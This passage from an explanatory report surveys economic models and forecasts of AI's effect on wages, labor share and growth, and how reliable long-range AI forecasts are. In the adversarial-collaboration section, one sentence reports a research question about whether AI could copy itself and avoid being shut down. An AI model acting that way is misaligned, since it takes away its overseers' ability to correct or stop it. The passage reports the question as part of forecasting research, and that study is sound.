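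In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income falls toward zero even if wages don't fall, because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. Labor's share can't exceed the share of all computing power, human and machine, that human brains provide. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one brain, which gives about 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ for eight billion people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the total for the world's AI systems at about 10²² in 2025.

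Machines would need roughly 800 to 800,000 times more computing power to match all human brains. If their capacity kept tripling every year, this would take 6 to 12 years. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 16 to 34. The ceiling on labor's share would then fall to half between the early 2030s and the late 2050s. This calculation assumes that AGI already exists and needs as much computing power as a brain, so more efficient algorithms would make the date earlier.

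This outcome could arrive gradually or abruptly. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole occupation at once. Meanwhile, people in jobs that machines still can't do would earn unusually high wages.

### What could keep people in demand

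Some buyers may want a person even if a machine is just as good. If customers would pay $20 an hour extra for a human, the ceiling in the bookkeeping example rises from $2 to $22. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples.

A fairly small amount of this demand could support good wages in a rich economy. American workers now receive about 55% of output. If output grew tenfold and people spent a tenth of it on services provided by people, labor income would be about 80% higher than today, although owners of capital would receive the other nine-tenths of output.

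Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would last. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh add that human judges could become hard to defend if machines were clearly fairer. These thought experiments are most convincing where mistakes can do serious harm, as when a worse diagnosis kills a patient. They are less convincing for something like a song at a wedding, where amateurishness may be part of the appeal. There is little direct evidence either way, because few customers have been able to choose between a person and an equally good machine.

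There is better evidence that legal responsibility could preserve paid work, since licensing laws already require people in medicine and other professions. But the law may require very few of them. If a doctor spends six minutes approving an AI system's work on a case that used to take her half an hour, the same number of patients needs only a fifth as much of her time. Legislatures can also change the rules, so today's laws are weak evidence of what will be required in the 2040s.

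People may also have to oversee AI, as Catalini and colleagues argue. AI's current unreliability supports their argument for the next few years, but the case for the long run is theoretical. Restrepo instead assumes that AI systems will eventually need no human guidance.

People might keep doing other work because automating it isn't worth the compute. Restrepo calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests hospitality, crafts and live performance as examples. Such jobs could last indefinitely and give people something to do, but their pay would stay below the cost of the compute that could replace them and wouldn't keep growing.

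Owning scarce things, such as land, energy or computing hardware, could provide income without work. There is strong evidence that ownership is valuable and very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. Most people could not live on what they own now, so if the share of income paid for work fell, they would depend on redistribution or wider ownership.

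### What forecasters expect by 2050

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have or are seeking paid work, to decline gradually rather than collapse.

| Economists' median forecast for the United States | Recent level | 2050 | 2050 if AI advances rapidly by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
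| Labor share of output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Blue-collar share of the labor force | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| Care and service share of the labor force | 46% | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| Unemployment rate | About 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

In these forecasts, rapid progress reduces labor's share but raises workers' incomes. Karger and colleagues calculate that output in 2050 would be 25% higher under rapid progress than in the unconditional forecast. Multiplying output by the labor share in each forecast gives about 13% more total labor income, or 19% more per person in the labor force. Korinek and Suh, by contrast, simulate a wage collapse under AGI. AI experts are more pessimistic about the rapid scenario, with median forecasts of 40% for the labor share and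 $95,000 for household income.

The income forecasts are hard to reconcile with the other forecasts. At the economists' growth rate of 2.5%, output would rise by about 85% in 25 years, yet they expect median household income to rise by only 16% from 2023 to 2050. Population growth and a lower labor share explain part of the gap. Explaining the rest of the gap would require a large increase in inequality among workers, or respondents may have answered each question separately and stayed close to recent figures.

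The medians also don't show the economists' considerable uncertainty. When the researchers pooled the economists' probability curves for the rapid scenario, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050.

Karger and colleagues attribute around 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. They subtracted the 55.0% participation forecast for that scenario from the 59.2% forecast for slow progress. The gap of 4.2 percentage points, applied to about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, is 11 million people, which they rounded down.

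This is a rough estimate of AI's effect, as they acknowledge. The slow scenario still includes some AI, and a world with rapid progress could differ from it in other ways, such as politics. The population will also probably grow. A fall in participation also isn't the same as a loss of jobs, because it includes people who retire early after their shares soar and leaves out people who lose a job and keep looking for another. Including the economists' unemployment forecasts, 5% for slow progress and 6% for rapid, would raise the number to about 12 million.

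### What employment data show so far

The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update, the same researchers put employment in this group 19% below that of its peers, but found no widespread displacement. One reading is that AI does junior employees' tasks first and will later do those of more senior employees.

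Something other than AI may also have reduced hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed American industries had lagged since late 2022, while wages had not fallen. Both explanations could be partly right, since firms may hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve, even before they use it much.

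This evidence is of little help in predicting the 2040s. AI still assists only a small share of working hours, so current data mostly show what happens when machines take over a few tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise at that stage whether or not they later collapse. Stable wages and fewer jobs for young programmers are therefore both weak evidence about whether a collapse will come.

### Signs that would favor each model

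Pay in jobs that machines can't yet do would be the best early test of Korinek and Suh's model. If displaced office workers became electricians and carers and wages in those jobs kept rising, labor would still be scarce. If those wages instead fell for several years while output grew quickly, automation would be outpacing investment. Researchers would have to distinguish this from an ordinary recession, in which output and wages can both be weak.

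Restrepo's model predicts a close link between pay and the price of compute. If AI could do all of a translator's work, her hourly rate should fall toward the cost of running the AI, and keep falling as that cost fell. If translators' rates instead stayed well above that cost for a decade, customers would be paying for something the AI didn't provide, such as trust or someone to hold responsible.

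The labor share could show whether the economists' forecasts are too cautious. They expect it to be 54.3% in 2030, or 52.0% if AI advances rapidly. If it fell to 45% by the mid-2030s, about 15 years earlier than they expect even with rapid progress, that would suggest income was moving to the owners of machines much faster than they thought. Total pay would show whether workers were getting poorer, since it can rise even as their share falls if output grows enough.

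## How reliable are long-range AI forecasts, and what could test them early?

Nobody can score a forecast of growth or wages in 2045 until 2045. Before then, people can judge how far to trust it by looking at how similar forecasters did on shorter-range questions, checking how the forecast was made, or looking for evidence that arrives sooner.

### The record on short questions

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. The organizers rewarded accurate predictions and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress on four measures.

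| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

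Better language models caused all four of these outcomes, so the superforecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were unrelated.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. A simple correction, such as moving every date earlier, would therefore have made some forecasts worse. Two examples are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to be more careful about early dates for robots and power plants than for software.

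Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

Later panels have made similar mistakes. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The gap overstates the error somewhat, because the score came from solving five of 15 problems and the set of problems changes.

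The panel's next test had a similar result. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, depicted AI overtaking the best human programmers early in 2027. His group later compared the scenario with events in 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. During 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 to about 2033. Cautious forecasters have mostly underestimated test scores, while the boldest have been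 too early in expecting high scores to turn into broad ability.

### Why two good years say little about twenty

Suppose one forecaster thinks a decisive breakthrough has a 1% chance each year, and another thinks the chance is 5%. The first would give a 98% chance of two years passing without a breakthrough, and the second would give 90%. If those two years pass without one, someone who started out trusting the forecasters equally should trust the first only slightly more, at 52% to 48%. After twenty years without one, the split would be 70% to 30%.

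Forecasting two years ahead also takes a different skill from forecasting twenty years ahead. Most things change slowly over two years, so a forecaster can do well by assuming that trends will continue. Over twenty years, the main problem is judging which trends will break, and a good two-year record contains few examples of such judgments.

The tournament's data fit this explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, including AI, so choosing the most accurate people wouldn't have favored either side. People therefore can't settle a dispute about 2050 by pointing to who did best on questions about 2024. Skill may still help at long range, but nobody knows yet whose long-range views are right.

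Some of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030 and will provide a somewhat longer test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts, who thought it nine times as likely, but a no would be little evidence for either group over the other, because both expect it.

### How ten steps produce a forecast of 0.4%

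Readers can find problems in a forecast's structure long before its date arrives. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) divided the path to AGI into ten steps and multiplied their probabilities. Their high standard requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043, and companies to have deployed it at scale by then.

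| Step by 2043, if the earlier steps succeed | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies greatly expand chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
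| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

No single step looks absurd, and only two have a probability below 46%. Critics object that the steps are correlated, because AI that learns quickly would also help design chips and robots. Success at one step should therefore make the others much more likely.

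A simpler example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that technology advances quickly, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise, each has a 40% chance. Overall, each step then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five chances together gives 3%. But the true chance that all five succeed is about 13%, and nearly all of it comes from the fast case. After four successes, a forecaster should be fairly sure that technology is advancing quickly and give the fifth step an 83% chance instead of 50%.

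Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. They concede this, but say that each of their probabilities already assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster if AGI is close. They also think regulation and war would be more likely in that case, so some correlations lower the final probability.

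The reply is correct that multiplication gives the right answer if every conditional probability is right. But people find it hard to imagine having already been surprised four times, and they tend to give each step roughly the probability it would have today. A useful check is to calculate the average probability per step that a different final answer would require. The ten figures have a geometric mean of about 58%, which gives a final answer of 0.4%. A final answer of 10% would require a mean of 79%.

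The cost step matters most, and it depends heavily on an estimate of the brain's computation. The paper puts this at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100 times the highest estimate that Restrepo cites. It also estimates that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains in 2023 and would improve by no more than about 100-fold within 15 years. To close the remaining gap, AI would have to use roughly 1,000 times less computation than a brain. If the lower estimates of the brain's computation are right, most or all of that gap disappears. Raising the probability of this step from 16% to 80%, with the others unchanged, would increase the total fivefold, but only to 2%.

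Forecasters can check this step before 2043 by measuring each year how much it costs to have AI do an hour's worth of different kinds of skilled work, including the cost of failed attempts and human supervision.

### Nordhaus's tests for accelerating growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked in ordinary economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth. In his model, if the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else is above one, businesses will spend a growing share of their money on computers and software as these get cheaper, and growth will eventually accelerate without limit. In his example, with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

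This theory predicts changes that should appear well before growth takes off. Nordhaus tested six of them on American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates three of those tests every month and adds other indicators.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford's result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
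| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Negative | Dropped because theory doesn't give a clear direction |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Positive | One strong and two mild results |
| Official statistics are missing productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

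Nordhaus extended the trends in his two positive tests to estimate when growth might pass 20% a year. Capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach the necessary 80% around 2100. The other test gave a date more than a century away. If the theory is right, these dates could be much too late, because he extended the trends in a straight line and the theory predicts that they will accelerate.

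In July 2026, Stanford rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. Overall, it found no decisive evidence. Growth in output, productivity and total energy use looked normal, while electricity generation was growing slightly faster than usual.

Stanford compares each of 12 indicators with simulations based on data up to 2019, and calls a result mild if it is above the 80th percentile and strong if it is above the 95th. Six of the 12 were positive, while about 2.4 would pass the lower bar by chance if nothing had changed. But the simulations hold each trend flat from 2010, so a share that was already rising before then can count as evidence simply by continuing to rise. Both strong results are long-running trends of this kind, and they would be more convincing if they had sped up since 2022.

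Tests such as measuring productivity growth are unlikely to give a false result, but they are slow. Productivity growth is close to the outcome people want to predict, so by the time it clearly accelerates, the forecast will already be coming true.

### What interest rates could reveal

Investors who buy a 30-year bond have to form a view of the 2040s now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors' beliefs about AI should therefore affect long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or to be dead by then, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

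A standard version of the theory is

*real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × expected growth of consumption*

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% a year raises the interest rate by six percentage points. In their first version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

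However, low interest rates are strong evidence only against very confident forecasts. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, within 30 years, AI will bring either extinction or such abundance that a bond's repayment is worthless to them. A 30-year bond should then be worth 10% less, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points, so rates could still be low. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points, which would be much easier to detect.

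Some models predict larger effects on interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that the income from AI labor will go to people who are already wealthy when transformative AI arrives. In its main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before AI has changed anything. Actual rates are far lower, so investors either don't expect such AI soon or don't think wealth will be rewarded in that way.

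The most direct evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which studied US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. This is puzzling because yields should have risen if investors had treated those releases as a sign of faster growth or greater danger.

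In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. If the effects of all 30 releases had lasted and added up, expected growth would have fallen by almost 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Other explanations seem more likely:

- **Safer government debt.** Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good news about AI improves the outlook for public finances, so investors accept a lower yield.
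- **Unequal gains.** If AI makes wealthy shareholders richer, and they save much of what they gain, they will bid up the price of safe bonds.
- **Fear of a disaster that people survive.** Extinction makes saving pointless, but a crash or a war makes safe savings more valuable.

None of these explanations easily fits every result. Dan Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

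Expected growth could also be high without raising rates much, because uncertainty makes people save more. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from companies' AI spending that expected long-term growth is about 7% a year, with considerable risk. In their model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by three points. That extra return may therefore reveal more about AI than the safe rate does.

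Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable, but new goods might not. For example, someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for aging in 2045 has good reason to save for it.

Interest rates also respond to many things besides AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate at the Federal Reserve in which one governor argued that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing the natural rate down. The link with growth does hold in some periods, and the economics writer Matthew Klein notes that real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s. But a modest rise today could have several causes. Stanford's July 2026 results rate the 10-year real rate as mild evidence, while another edition of *Tracking the economic singularity*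 rates it as neutral, although both describe the data in the same words.

A rise of several percentage points in 30-year real interest rates, without a debt crisis or change in central bank policy to explain it, would be a much better signal. It could appear years before GDP changed, though it would not show whether investors expected great wealth or catastrophe.

### Pairing people who disagree

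Another way to find early tests is to ask people who disagree what would change their minds. In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views about catastrophe by 2100.

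The worried participants and the skeptics understood each other's arguments well but hardly changed their forecasts. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Short-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes.

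The main reason is that the groups disagreed much less about the technology than about what would follow from it. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics.

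The study was about catastrophe, and its 22 participants weren't a representative sample. Still, the pattern is similar among economists, who disagree mostly about how the same AI would affect growth. A new benchmark result can't settle that dispute. The 5% figure also averages over likely and unlikely results, so a rare result could change people's views much more. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest looking for such results, and a similar study of explosive growth could ask economists and AI researchers to name them in advance.

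### How far one observation should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update:

*new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the observation is if the claim is true*

Suppose someone gives explosive growth by 2060 a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks investment's share of American output has a 40% chance of passing 30% by 2033 if explosive growth is coming, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the share passes 30% by then, her odds quadruple to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 13, or 31%. If it doesn't, her probability falls to about 7%.

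A second observation of the same strength would raise her belief from 31% to 64%, but only if it was independent of the first. A boom in data center construction could raise investment, electricity use and information technology's share of capital together. Counting these as three independent signs would repeat the error of treating the tournament's four AI surprises as unrelated.

People who agree completely about the evidence can also end up further apart. The same observation can move a skeptic from 1% to 4% and a believer from 50% to 80%. Bringing them close together would take several strong, independent observations, or one that would be nearly impossible if one side were right.

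### Three proposed indicators

Shenk, writing in AI Frontiers, proposes watching wages in different occupations, AI adoption in regulated industries, and research productivity. Wages bear on the dispute over which work AI can do, adoption on whether institutions will let AI do that work, and research productivity on whether AI can speed up innovation.

| Indicator | Result that would favor large effects | Earliest useful answer | Main source of confusion |
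|---|---|---|---|
| Wage gaps across occupations | Gaps shrink faster than retraining can explain | Around 2030 | Wages can rise before they fall |
| Adoption in regulated industries | Use spreads as fast there as elsewhere | Now | Use may be shallow |
| Research output per researcher | Output grows with computing power instead of staff | Early to mid-2030s | More papers may not mean more discoveries |

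The dates are rough judgments. Adoption data arrive first but are the weakest evidence. American health care businesses already use AI slightly more than the average business does, but that would be almost as likely with slow growth as with explosive growth. The figure would be stronger evidence if it counted decisions that AI now makes alone and that once required a licensed professional.

Wages are a slower signal, and also an ambiguous one. Shenk argues that if copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up, AI is automating only easy tasks. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise in the remaining human jobs even on the way to full automation, so the same pattern could appear if nurses' jobs were the next to be automated. Shrinking wage gaps are less ambiguous, provided researchers can rule out other causes, such as higher minimum wages or a shortage of manual workers.

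Research output is the measure most directly relevant to growth after 2035, because very fast growth probably requires faster innovation. In May 2026, AI Frontiers reported that American patents per researcher showed no turning point and that drug approvals were taking as long as before. This is only weak evidence against an acceleration, since patents and drug trials take years. Counting papers or patents would be quicker but less reliable, because AI makes both easier to write.

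A better measure would count only results that others had confirmed, from research groups that greatly increased their use of AI while keeping the same number of people. Materials science and chip design could provide such results within a few years, well before medicine. If confirmed discoveries in several fields rose roughly in line with the computing power that researchers used, that would justify a much larger update toward explosive growth than the fourfold one in the example. If discoveries were still rising in line with the number of researchers in the mid-2030s, even though AI could by then do most of a scientist's desk work, the case for a very fast 2040s would be much weaker.
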